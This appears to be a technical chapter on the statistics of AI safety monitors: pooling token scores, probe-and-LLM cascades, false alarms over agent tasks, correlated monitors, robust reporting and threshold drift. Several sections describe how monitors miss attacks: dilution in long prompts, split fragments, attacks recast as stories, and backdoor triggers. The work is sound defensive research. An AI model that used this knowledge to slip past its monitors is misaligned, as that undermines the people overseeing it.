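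## Combining many scores into one

Monitors often combine many scores, one for each token, step or monitor, into a single score that they compare with a threshold. Limiting the effect of extreme scores, as is usually advised, can do harm here, because in a long conversation a few tokens with extreme scores may be the attack. A median over all the tokens ignores those scores, and a mean dilutes them. A maximum keeps them, but it also lets one harmless token with a high score raise an alarm.

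### Pooling rules and a short attack

If token scores run from 0 to 1, one token among n can change their mean by at most 1/n, so an attack has to fill a large part of the conversation to raise the mean noticeably. The maximum can rise from 0 to 1 because of a single token, so it can detect an attack that is only one token long.

Several rules lie between these two:

- **Rolling mean, then maximum.** The monitor averages every run of w neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. One token changes the result by at most 1/w, and an attack of w tokens registers in full.
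- **Exponential moving average, then maximum.** After each token the monitor updates a running value, new = α · score + (1 − α) · old, and keeps the highest value reached. One token changes it by at most α. With α = 0.5, the first token of an attack closes half of the gap between the harmless level and the attack's level, and three tokens close seven eighths of it.
- **Softmax weighting.** This is a weighted mean in which a token with score s has weight exp(s/φ). A large φ gives nearly the mean, and a small one nearly the maximum.
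- **Attention weighting.** The weights come from a second function that the probe learns in training. One token can receive almost all the weight, and an attack can receive almost none.
- **Top-k mean.** The monitor averages the k highest token scores, wherever they occur. One token changes the result by at most 1/k, and k attack tokens register in full.

The table shows how these rules score variations on a conversation of 1,000 harmless tokens that each score 0.05. Every rule gives the original conversation a pooled score of 0.05. The first variation adds one stray harmless token at 0.95, the second adds 20 neighbouring attack tokens at 0.80, and the third puts the same attack among 100,000 harmless tokens. The last two columns give the most that one token can raise the pooled score when the other 999 score 0, and the number of attack tokens needed to raise the 1,000-token conversation's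 pooled score above 0.30.

| Rule | One stray token | 20-token attack | Attack among 100,000 | Largest rise from one token | Attack tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 501 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Rolling mean of 10, then maximum | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Rolling mean of 100, then maximum | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 34 |
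| Moving average (α = 0.5), then maximum | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Softmax (φ = 0.2) | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 12 |
| Top-10 mean | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Rolling median of 10, then maximum | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 |

Under the maximum, the stray token scores higher than the attack, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the stray token. The mean ranks them correctly, but ordinary variation between harmless conversations would hide a difference of 0.01. Softmax weighting works at 1,000 tokens but fails at 100,000, because there are then enough harmless tokens to outweigh the attack.

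The 10-token rolling mean and the top-10 mean do equally well here, but ten stray tokens far apart would raise the top-10 mean to 0.95 and leave the rolling mean at 0.14. But Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful request into fragments across a longer text. A rolling mean can miss these attacks, while a top-k mean can catch them if the fragments score high individually.

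The last row shows where a median is useful in pooling, which is inside a short window. It ignores the stray token completely and still registers an attack of five tokens. (If half of a window already scores high, one more token can move its median a lot.)

Most probes pool logits, so the limits in the table apply to them only if the operator clips the logits first.

#### Several high tokens in a row

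Another way to ignore a lone high-scoring token is to raise an alarm only after m consecutive tokens exceed the threshold. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tried this on probes that predict when a language model will get stuck repeating itself. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.9998, they kept the highest score in each response and reset all the others to the minimum. With the maximum as the pooled score, the AUROC did not change, because the highest scores were the same. When an alarm required four high tokens in a row, the altered probe never raised one.

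The requirement also let the researchers lower the original probe's token threshold while keeping false alarms at 1% of healthy responses in the validation data, and the share of tokens flagged inside the repetition rose from 82% to 88%. But a single low token interrupts a run. Requiring four high tokens among any six neighbours would tolerate one or two low tokens.

Using the maximum can also make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects each training update. The developers of the 2025 predecessor to the filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe trained it partly on the running maximum. This matches live use, where a system that has stopped an answer halfway cannot reverse the decision. To limit the instability, they blended this objective with one that uses every token.

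### Google DeepMind's test on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues compared pooling rules on requests for help with cyberattacks, using probes that read the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts. They also chose the thresholds on short prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. For the long tests, they placed coding questions or attack requests before, after or between large blocks of public code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

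Some of their probes have several "heads", each of which learns its own way of scoring tokens. The probes based on maxima add up the highest token score from each head.

| Probe and pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention weighting | 87.88% | 0% |
| Linear probe, moving average then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
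| Maximum for each head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum for each head, 20 heads | 0% | 82.14% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention weighting, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean-pooled probe detected short cyberattacks fairly well, missing only 13.69% of them. It did worse on long ones because the surrounding code diluted the attack. Attention weighting was affected almost as much, even though it can in principle give all its weight to the attack.

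The false alarms in the row with 20 heads occur because longer prompts have more chances to contain a spuriously high score. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 gets such a score, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then has a 1% chance of containing one, while a 900,000-token prompt is almost certain to. A threshold that suits the maximum on short prompts is therefore far too low on long ones. Kramár and colleagues found that probes pooled by maxima varied widely between training runs, so the gap between 7.76% and 82.14% may be partly luck.

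The probe with 10-token windows was selected for further work after its test results were known, so its figures may be slightly optimistic. Training on long prompts gave similar accuracy but used 22 times the resources. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attack requests that another model had rewritten as stories. Pooling can't detect an attack if all of its tokens score low.

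#### The two-threshold cascade

Kramár and colleagues then used this probe in a cascade with three monitoring zones, in which a language model makes the final classification of prompts in the middle zone.

The search for the two thresholds starts with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. It then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step choosing the end that adds less error per language model call avoided. Changes at one end don't affect the other, so the search is fast even on a large validation set.

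When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and it cost roughly one fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the error rise again, because Flash misjudged some prompts that the probe had judged correctly.

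A cascade also affects the choice of pooling rule. A stray token that pushes a harmless prompt over the lower threshold causes one unnecessary call to the language model, but if pooling dilutes an attack below that threshold, the attack never reaches the language model. The lower threshold should therefore use a sensitive rule, such as a maximum over short windows. If the upper threshold blocks prompts without further review, it should use a steadier rule.

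### When the danger is spread over the text

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite ranking in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes read the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. The researchers compared six pooling rules on six outside datasets. Attention, softmax and the mean did best. The maximum and a 40-token rolling mean came close only on a set of medical dialogues, and using only the last token did worst.

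The two results are compatible because the researchers were trying to detect different things. In the DeepMind test, the attack was a short passage in a huge prompt. McKenzie and colleagues were looking for high-stakes conversations. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and their texts had at most about 4,000 tokens, so dilution was a smaller problem.

Even so, their attention probe made both kinds of mistake. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Putting a request for a holiday itinerary before a harmful request lowered the score. At a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested.

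McKenzie and colleagues' cascade sends the items closest to the median score to a language model and averages the two scores. This worked because half of the test items were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between high-stakes items and the rest. If only one live conversation in a thousand is dangerous, the median conversation is harmless, and the cascade sends the wrong items to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this selection rule for deployment.

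#### Choosing the window

Choosing the length of a rolling window effectively means guessing how long an attack will last. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when that guess is wrong. Its monitor looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a secret trigger. It uses a common method for speeding up language models, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The large model usually rejects many more of the proposed tokens when a backdoor is active.

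Averaging the rejections over a whole response separated triggered from normal responses with an AUROC of 0.97. After the researchers appended 200 harmless tokens to the triggered responses, the AUROC fell to 0.54, little better than chance. With an average over only the first eight tokens, it fell from 0.94 to 0.89. That short window works when the signal comes early, as it did in these attacks, but would miss a signal that starts later. Wen and colleagues suggest searching for the most suspicious segment instead.

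The same problem arises when an operator pools scores from several requests by one user. When every request triggered the backdoor, averaging five scores raised the AUROC from 0.93–0.97 to 1.00. When only one request in a window of 100 triggered it, averaging in the other 99 scores hid it. But when 5% of requests over a long period triggered it, a window of about 100 was necessary to detect it. Wen and colleagues recommend using several window lengths at once, such as 1, 10 and 100 requests, and raising an alarm if any window's average crosses its threshold. Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm, so the operator has to set the thresholds for all the windows together.

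### False alarms over a whole task

An agent's task may have dozens of steps, and an alarm at any step interrupts the task. If each step of a harmless task has a false alarm rate of p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao calculates how quickly this chance grows with n when p is 5%. The last column gives the range of this chance if the steps may depend on each other in any way.

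| Steps | Chance of a false alarm, independent steps | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5–25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5–50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5–100% |

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If an odd file name raises the score at one step, it will probably raise it at the next, so false alarms cluster in a few tasks and the true rate is lower than the one in the middle column, though usually still well above 5%.

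An operator can keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks by allowing 0.5% per step, regardless of how the steps are related. If alarms cluster, this limit is stricter than necessary and lowers detection. It is better to pool the step scores in each harmless calibration task exactly as the live monitor will, then apply the counting rules for certified thresholds to the pooled scores. De Negri and colleagues do the equivalent for tokens, setting their threshold by the share of healthy responses with any alarm. If a response has 4,096 independent tokens, a 5% limit per response allows a false alarm rate of only about one in 80,000 per token.

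The calibration tasks must be about as long as the live ones. A threshold set on ten-step tasks will give too many false alarms on fifty-step tasks, for the same reason that thresholds set on short prompts failed on long ones.

### Several monitors on the same item

An operator with several monitors can average their scores, take the median or maximum, or raise an alarm when at least k of n monitors do. If all the monitors use the same scale and threshold, the maximum is a 1-of-n vote and the median of an odd number of monitors is a majority vote. When the scales differ, a vote is safer than an average, because each monitor can keep its own threshold.

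A k-of-n vote tolerates k − 1 monitors stuck at a high score, since they can't raise an alarm without another vote. It also tolerates n − k monitors stuck at a low score, since the k working monitors can still raise one. The table shows this for five monitors, each with a 5% false alarm rate and a 70% detection rate. The last two columns assume the monitors err independently.

| Monitors needed for an alarm | Stuck high, tolerated | Stuck low, tolerated | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
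|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (maximum) | 0 | 4 | 22.6% | 99.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.3% | 96.9% |
| 3 of 5 (median) | 2 | 2 | 0.1% | 83.7% |
| 5 of 5 (minimum) | 4 | 0 | Almost 0 | 16.8% |

Averaging limits a faulty monitor's effect but doesn't remove it. One of five monitors can move the mean by at most 0.2, which may be enough to push it across a threshold. If one monitor gives 0.95 and the others 0.05, the mean is 0.23, the median 0.05 and the maximum 0.95.

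The right way to combine scores depends on why the monitors disagree. If five monitors all look for the same danger, a lone high score is probably a mistake, so the median or a 2-of-5 vote works well. If one looks for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, a lone high score may come from the only monitor able to recognise the attack, and the median would discard it. The maximum is the right choice for specialist monitors, but each then needs a stricter threshold because any one of them can trigger a false alarm. If five monitors each have a 1% false alarm rate, their combined rate is at most 5%.

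#### When monitors make the same mistakes

The two rates in the table depend heavily on the monitors making mistakes independently. If all five monitors always make the same mistakes, every vote gives 5% false alarms and 70% detection, the same as a single monitor.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how close language models come to this extreme. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better explanation of a situation. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

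Kohli marked each judge's answers as right or wrong and computed the average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges. If k judges have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of one judge. Independent judges would give 1/k. The panel is therefore worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. On MNLI the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

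| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same quality. An operator should therefore not treat a unanimous "harmless" from several language models as near-certain.

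The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified that judge from the same answers used in the comparison. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to pick. A panel protects against picking a poor judge. This fits the finding by Verga and colleagues (2024) that panels did better than single judges. As Kohli points out, they compared panels with the average judge.

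Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates with a standard statistical model, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when the methods could use the correct answers. Neither approach models the correlations between judges. Kohli cites a method from Zhao and colleagues (2025) that does model them and reduced combination errors by up to 25%, so better formulas may still help somewhat, though not on items that every judge gets wrong.

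Kohli's judges assessed language rather than danger, so monitors for attacks could be more or less correlated than those judges. But other evidence also points to language models sharing errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

Adding monitors that use different information is more promising than adding judges of the same type. By the formula above, two monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth 1.8 votes, almost as many as five of Kohli's judges on MNLI (1.96). Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a separate classifier that reads the text gave stronger protection than either alone. McKenzie and colleagues found the same for many pairs of probe and language model, even some in which the language model was weaker than the probe. But one very weak language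 model made the combination much worse than the probe alone, so using different information isn't enough if the monitor is bad.

An operator can measure the correlation between monitors on labelled examples, but should measure it separately for harmless items and attacks. Monitors that raise false alarms on different items may still miss the same attacks, and a single correlation over all items would hide this. The number of known attacks that every monitor missed is also worth reporting, because no vote can catch those attacks.

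## Reporting results that a few cases do not dominate

Once an operator sets the thresholds and pooling rules, other people judge the monitor by summary figures such as a detection rate, an average or a rank. A single extreme case affects some of these figures far more than others.

In a detection rate, each attack counts only as caught or missed, so no score can distort it by being huge. Its weakness is that many test sets contain few attacks. If a monitor catches nine of ten, one more miss lowers the rate from 90% to 80%. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), is a poor guide here. For ten catches out of ten it gives 100% ± 0, as if no doubt remained. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a study of how to test agents that operate apps, recommend the Wilson interval instead. With z = 1.96, it runs from centre − w to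 centre + w, where

centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

w = z / (1 + z²/n) · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))

Nine catches out of ten then give 60% to 98%, and ten out of ten give 72% to 100%.

### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC depends only on how often attacks score higher than harmless items, so one harmless item among n can change it by at most 1/n. Once that item scores above every attack, raising its score further does not change the AUROC.

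Because the AUROC resists outliers, it is a poor guide to how a monitor performs at low false alarm rates. Suppose two monitors each score 100 harmless items and ten attacks.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the attacks | All ten below the top 3 harmless items and above the other 97 | Seven above every harmless item, three halfway down |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

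Monitor A has the better AUROC but is useless at this setting. If faulty scores lift two of B's higher-scoring harmless items above every attack, B's AUROC falls only from 0.85 to 0.84, but at 1% false alarms it catches none of the seven attacks it caught before.

A small difference in AUROC can also accompany a large difference in detection. In Gao's test on high-stakes messages, adding a probe to a text-only monitor raised its AUROC from 0.940 to 0.957 and its detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%.

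Accuracy can also hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared safety classifiers that write out their reasoning before the verdict with ones that answer at once. Reasoning tended to improve accuracy. At its default threshold, a small Llama model trained to reason caught 77% of unsafe texts, averaged over nine test sets, with false alarms on 15% of safe ones. When the threshold was raised to allow only 1% false alarms, it caught 13.8%, while the version without reasoning caught 40.0%. Reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including scores that were wrong. In one case, an untrained model's estimated probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A few safe texts with scores that high are enough to push a strict threshold above the scores of most unsafe texts. Combining the scores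 from both modes recovered much of the loss.

The AUROC also stays the same when attacks become rarer, although a smaller share of alarms are then correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that for a violence prediction tool with an AUROC of 0.70, about 70% of high-risk flags are correct if half of the people assessed become violent, but only about 10% if 3% do. If monitor B kept its 70% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate on traffic with one attack per thousand items, only about one alarm in fifteen would be real. An operator should therefore publish the detection rate at the planned false alarm rate and the expected share of correct alarms, with the AUROC as a supplement.

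### Averages over many tasks

An overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one group of tasks is high. Gao's text-based monitor for AgentDojo had false alarms on 2.7% of harmless cases at the 5% setting. There were two false alarms, both on tasks in the chat program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose publishing a measure of evenness, called Harmony, next to a benchmark's average. They sort the questions into subdomains and give a subdomain less weight the further its accuracy lies from the mean. They judge this distance relative to the scaled MAD, with a minimum of 0.02, which avoids the problem of a MAD of zero. Harmony is the entropy of the weights, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even. When they removed overly similar questions, average accuracy shifted significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony and stayed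 fairly stable on the others. A single number is handy for comparing benchmarks, but for a monitor, a table of detection rates by type of attack is more useful because it shows which attacks the monitor detects poorly.

The harmonic mean has a different problem, since a few very low results can decide it. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which coding agents speed up existing programs, uses a harmonic mean over 498 tasks. Each task's result r is the agent's speedup divided by an expert's, and the overall score is

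498 / Σ 1/max(r, 0.001)

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum. A task on which it does ten times better than the expert adds 0.1, only 0.9 less. But a task with a result at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000, about twice as much as the other 497 tasks add together if the agent matches the expert on all of them.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten worst tasks contributed between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum for each of eight submissions. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with r = 0.00134 contributed 33.6%, and leaving it out would raise the score from 0.225 to about 0.34. Raising the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2, changed the rank of six of the eight submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first.

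The official score doesn't show whether an agent is mediocre throughout or failed badly on a handful of tasks. That doesn't necessarily make the score wrong, since a user may have good reason to penalize severe slowdowns.

Results for monitors also often include the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. The lower term pulls a harmonic mean down, which is usually desirable when there are only two terms. If 99% of a monitor's alarms are correct but it detects only 1% of attacks, its F1 is 0.02, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.50.

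### Two votes out of 57,477

Rankings turn tiny differences into whole places. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Software finds the model strengths that best fit the votes. Using AMIP, Huang and colleagues found that dropping two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first.

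That model had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote's pull on a model's strength is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted probability of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls it down by 0.95 and a win pulls it up by only 0.05, so one upset cancels 19 expected wins. No vote can pull by more than 1, so two votes were enough only because the leading models were almost tied.

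| Data set | Who judged | Votes dropped to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
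| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The true minimum may be lower in some rows, because the search can miss smaller sets. MT-bench was far more stable than the rest. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because of its 80 carefully designed questions and its expert judges. It also compares only six models, so its top model may have been further ahead. The kind of judge had no consistent effect on stability.

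Removing a few votes could also change rankings based on confidence intervals. In some arenas, the single leader no longer held first place alone. If two votes can swap first and second place, the two are best treated as tied, and someone choosing between monitors that close should decide on cost or on the types of attack each one catches.

### How many data sets it takes to rig a ranking

A developer might also deliberately try to win a ranking by training a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat this as an election in which the data sets are voters and the developer bribes some of them. They calculated the smallest number of data sets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming the model would score perfectly on those data sets and its scores on the others would not change.

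The count depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. Besides the mean and the median, they tested two ordinal rules, which use only the order of the models on each data set. Under pairwise majority, the winner must do at least as well as every other model on at least half of the data sets. The mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a data set, averaged over the data sets. The table gives the count for the median model on two well-known collections of tests.

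| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

If a benchmark ranks models by mean score, the developer picks the data sets with the most room for improvement and stops once the gains close the gap to the leader. If it ranks them by mean win rate, a large gain counts no more than a small one that overtakes the same rivals. The median offered no extra protection on BIG-Bench Hard, where scores cannot exceed 1, which already limits how much one data set can add to the mean.

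The mean does much worse when scores are unbounded. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) simulated 20 systems with such scores on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of them. Reversing two to five tasks ruined the ranking by means, while a method that adds up ranks in two stages withstood about ten reversals.

Ordinal rules also have drawbacks. A model's mean win rate can change when other models join or leave the comparison, which is one reason the HELM project used a mean score for a newer leaderboard in 2025. Pairwise majority can produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Because they use only rank order, ordinal rules also penalize a monitor as much for missing slightly more attacks of one type than a rival as for missing all attacks of that type.

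### The interquartile mean and performance profiles

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, often test algorithms on dozens of video games. They rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, but some games allow much higher scores. On the game James Bond, two algorithms scored above 50, which is enough to raise a mean over 55 games by about 0.9. The median can be too insensitive, because scores of zero on almost half of the games would leave it unchanged.

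Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean as a compromise between the mean and the median. It pools the runs from all the games and averages the middle half, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games to see how many runs a reliable comparison needs. Comparisons using the median needed roughly 50 to 100 runs per game, although researchers typically do three to ten. The interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals than the median for the same number of runs.

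They also recommended performance profiles, which show the whole distribution. For M tasks with N runs each, the profile at a level τ is

F(τ) = (number of runs that score above τ) / (MN)

A single run, however extreme its score, can change this curve by at most 1/(MN) at any level. The curve crosses 0.5 at the median score across all runs, and the area under it equals the mean score if no score is negative.

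Both tools are still in use. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means and performance profiles alongside ordinary means. D'Oro and colleagues took their title from the 2021 paper but use a plain mean over apps. Each of their runs either succeeds or fails, so no app can dominate the mean as James Bond did.

### Ninety-nine minor incidents and one grave one

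In a safety record, the highest value may be the one that matters. An extremely high score on one video game, by contrast, is weak evidence of an algorithm's general ability, so dropping it does no harm. Suppose a company rates the severity of the harm from each incident, where 1 is minor. System C has caused 99 incidents of severity 1 and one of severity 1,000, and system D has caused 100 incidents of severity 3.

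| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Median severity | 1 | 3 |
| Interquartile mean | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 10.99 | 3 |
| Mean of the worst five | 200.8 | 3 |
| Worst incident | 1,000 | 3 |

C's incidents add up to 1,099 units of harm, compared with 300 for D, even though C looks three times as safe by the median or the interquartile mean. The interquartile mean correctly describes C's typical incident, but the company should worry about the total harm instead.

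The ordinary mean is also a problem because it depends on the number 1,000, which someone had to choose. C's mean is higher than D's only if the grave incident has a severity above 201. A report that uses severity weights should therefore include the scale and the weight at which the conclusion would change.

C's sample mean also depends on chance. With one grave incident in 100, the Wilson interval for the true share runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, which puts C's long-run mean severity anywhere from about 3 to 55. If the true share is 1%, a sample of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing no grave one. C's sample mean would then be 1, and no statistic computed from those incidents could reveal the danger.

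The same problem affects tests of language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs can be rare for a "safe" model and still occur at the scale of deployment. A one-in-a-million output would probably not appear in 10,000 test responses, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion. The study estimates such probabilities using a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which requires access to the model's weights.

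Some evaluations report the tail directly. *SHARP* (2026), on social harms from language models, uses the average harm over the worst 5% of prompts, and found that models with similar means could differ sharply on this measure. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports quantiles of a harm score over 700 prompts, up to the 99th percentile. Quantiles are steadier than tail averages, but they don't reflect how bad the cases above them are. In system C, 99 of the 100 incidents have severity 1, so the 99th percentile, computed without interpolation, is also 1. The average of the worst five incidents reflects the grave one, but removing that incident would lower the average from 200.8 to 1.

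Weighting incidents by severity changes a monitor's detection rate just as drastically, because the rate then measures the share of the harm caught. The rate falls from 99% to 9% for a monitor that catches the 99 minor incidents but misses the grave one, and rises from 1% to 91% for a monitor that catches only the grave one.

### A reporting rule

Since no single figure covers both the typical case and the worst one, a report on a monitor should give:

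- a robust summary, such as the median or interquartile mean of severity, along with the detection rate at the planned false alarm rate
- the untrimmed mean, with the severity scale if there is one
- a list of the worst cases, including the gravest missed attacks, with a description of what happened in each
- intervals that respect clusters of related items
- the smallest known number of cases whose removal reverses the conclusion.

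The operator should choose the summaries before seeing the results. Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms could change with the metric, so almost anyone who chooses afterwards can find a favourable metric.

A confidence interval calculated without accounting for clusters is usually too narrow. Suppose a test makes ten attempts at each of 30 attacks and the monitor catches 80% of the 300 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the interval would be about ±4.5 percentage points. If results for the same attack have a correlation of 0.5, then by Kohli's formula for effective votes, ten attempts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the interval grows to about ±10.6 points.

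A cluster bootstrap accounts for dependence within clusters without a formula. The analyst draws whole clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, recomputes the result, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data analyses, draws whole tasks this way because the turns within a task are not independent. D'Oro and colleagues extend the method to several levels, such as scenarios and the runs within them. Gao drew whole medical specialties for the high-stakes messages. At the 10% setting, adding the probe raised detection by 7.6 points, but the interval ran from −1.9 to 22.1, so the gain could be due to chance.

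Finding how few cases must be removed to reverse a conclusion sometimes requires a search such as AMIP, but for two detection rates on the same attacks, counting is enough. If one monitor caught 34 of 38 attacks and another caught 31, removing three attacks that only the first one caught makes their detection rates equal. Removing a fourth puts the second monitor ahead, provided it caught at least one attack that the first one missed.

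If the count is low because the result depends on a few odd votes or a three-attack lead, the report should call the result a tie. If it is low because the result depends on one grave incident, as in the comparison of C and D, the report should open with that incident and explain how it happened and whether it could happen again.

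## Updating thresholds on live traffic

So far, the operator has computed each threshold once, from one calibration set. But a monitor that runs for months meets new users, new tasks and new versions of the model it watches, all of which can change how harmless items score. Operators therefore recompute thresholds from recent traffic. An extreme live score affects the decision about one item when the threshold is fixed, but if it enters the next recalculation, it affects every decision until it leaves the data. The effect can last even longer if those decisions determine which scores the operator keeps.

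Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) note in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that the few studies of how to choose thresholds typically assume that live data resemble the tuning data. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured what happens when they don't. Karne set the thresholds of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS messages flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat ones. The cause could be language, since English makes up 79% of the LMSYS messages and 46% of the WildChat ones, or it could be the placeholders for deleted personal details that appear in 28% of the LMSYS messages.

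Recomputing a threshold restores the false alarm rate, but it can also make a monitor miss more harmful requests. Karne tested seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that a language model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. All seven missed more of these requests with thresholds recomputed for LMSYS. WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258.

### A shift in the population or a few outliers

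Before recomputing anything, the operator needs to know whether harmless traffic as a whole has changed or a few extreme scores have arrived. The alarm rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose harmless scores used to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.04, so that a threshold of 0.184 flagged 1% of them. Two very different changes could each raise that share to 2.5%.

| | Old traffic | All scores 25% higher | 15 outliers at 1.00 per thousand |
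|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 0.184 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Median | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| 90% quantile | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.098 |
| 99% quantile | 0.184 | 0.230 | 1.00 |
| Largest gap between old and new cumulative shares | – | 0.082 | 0.015 |

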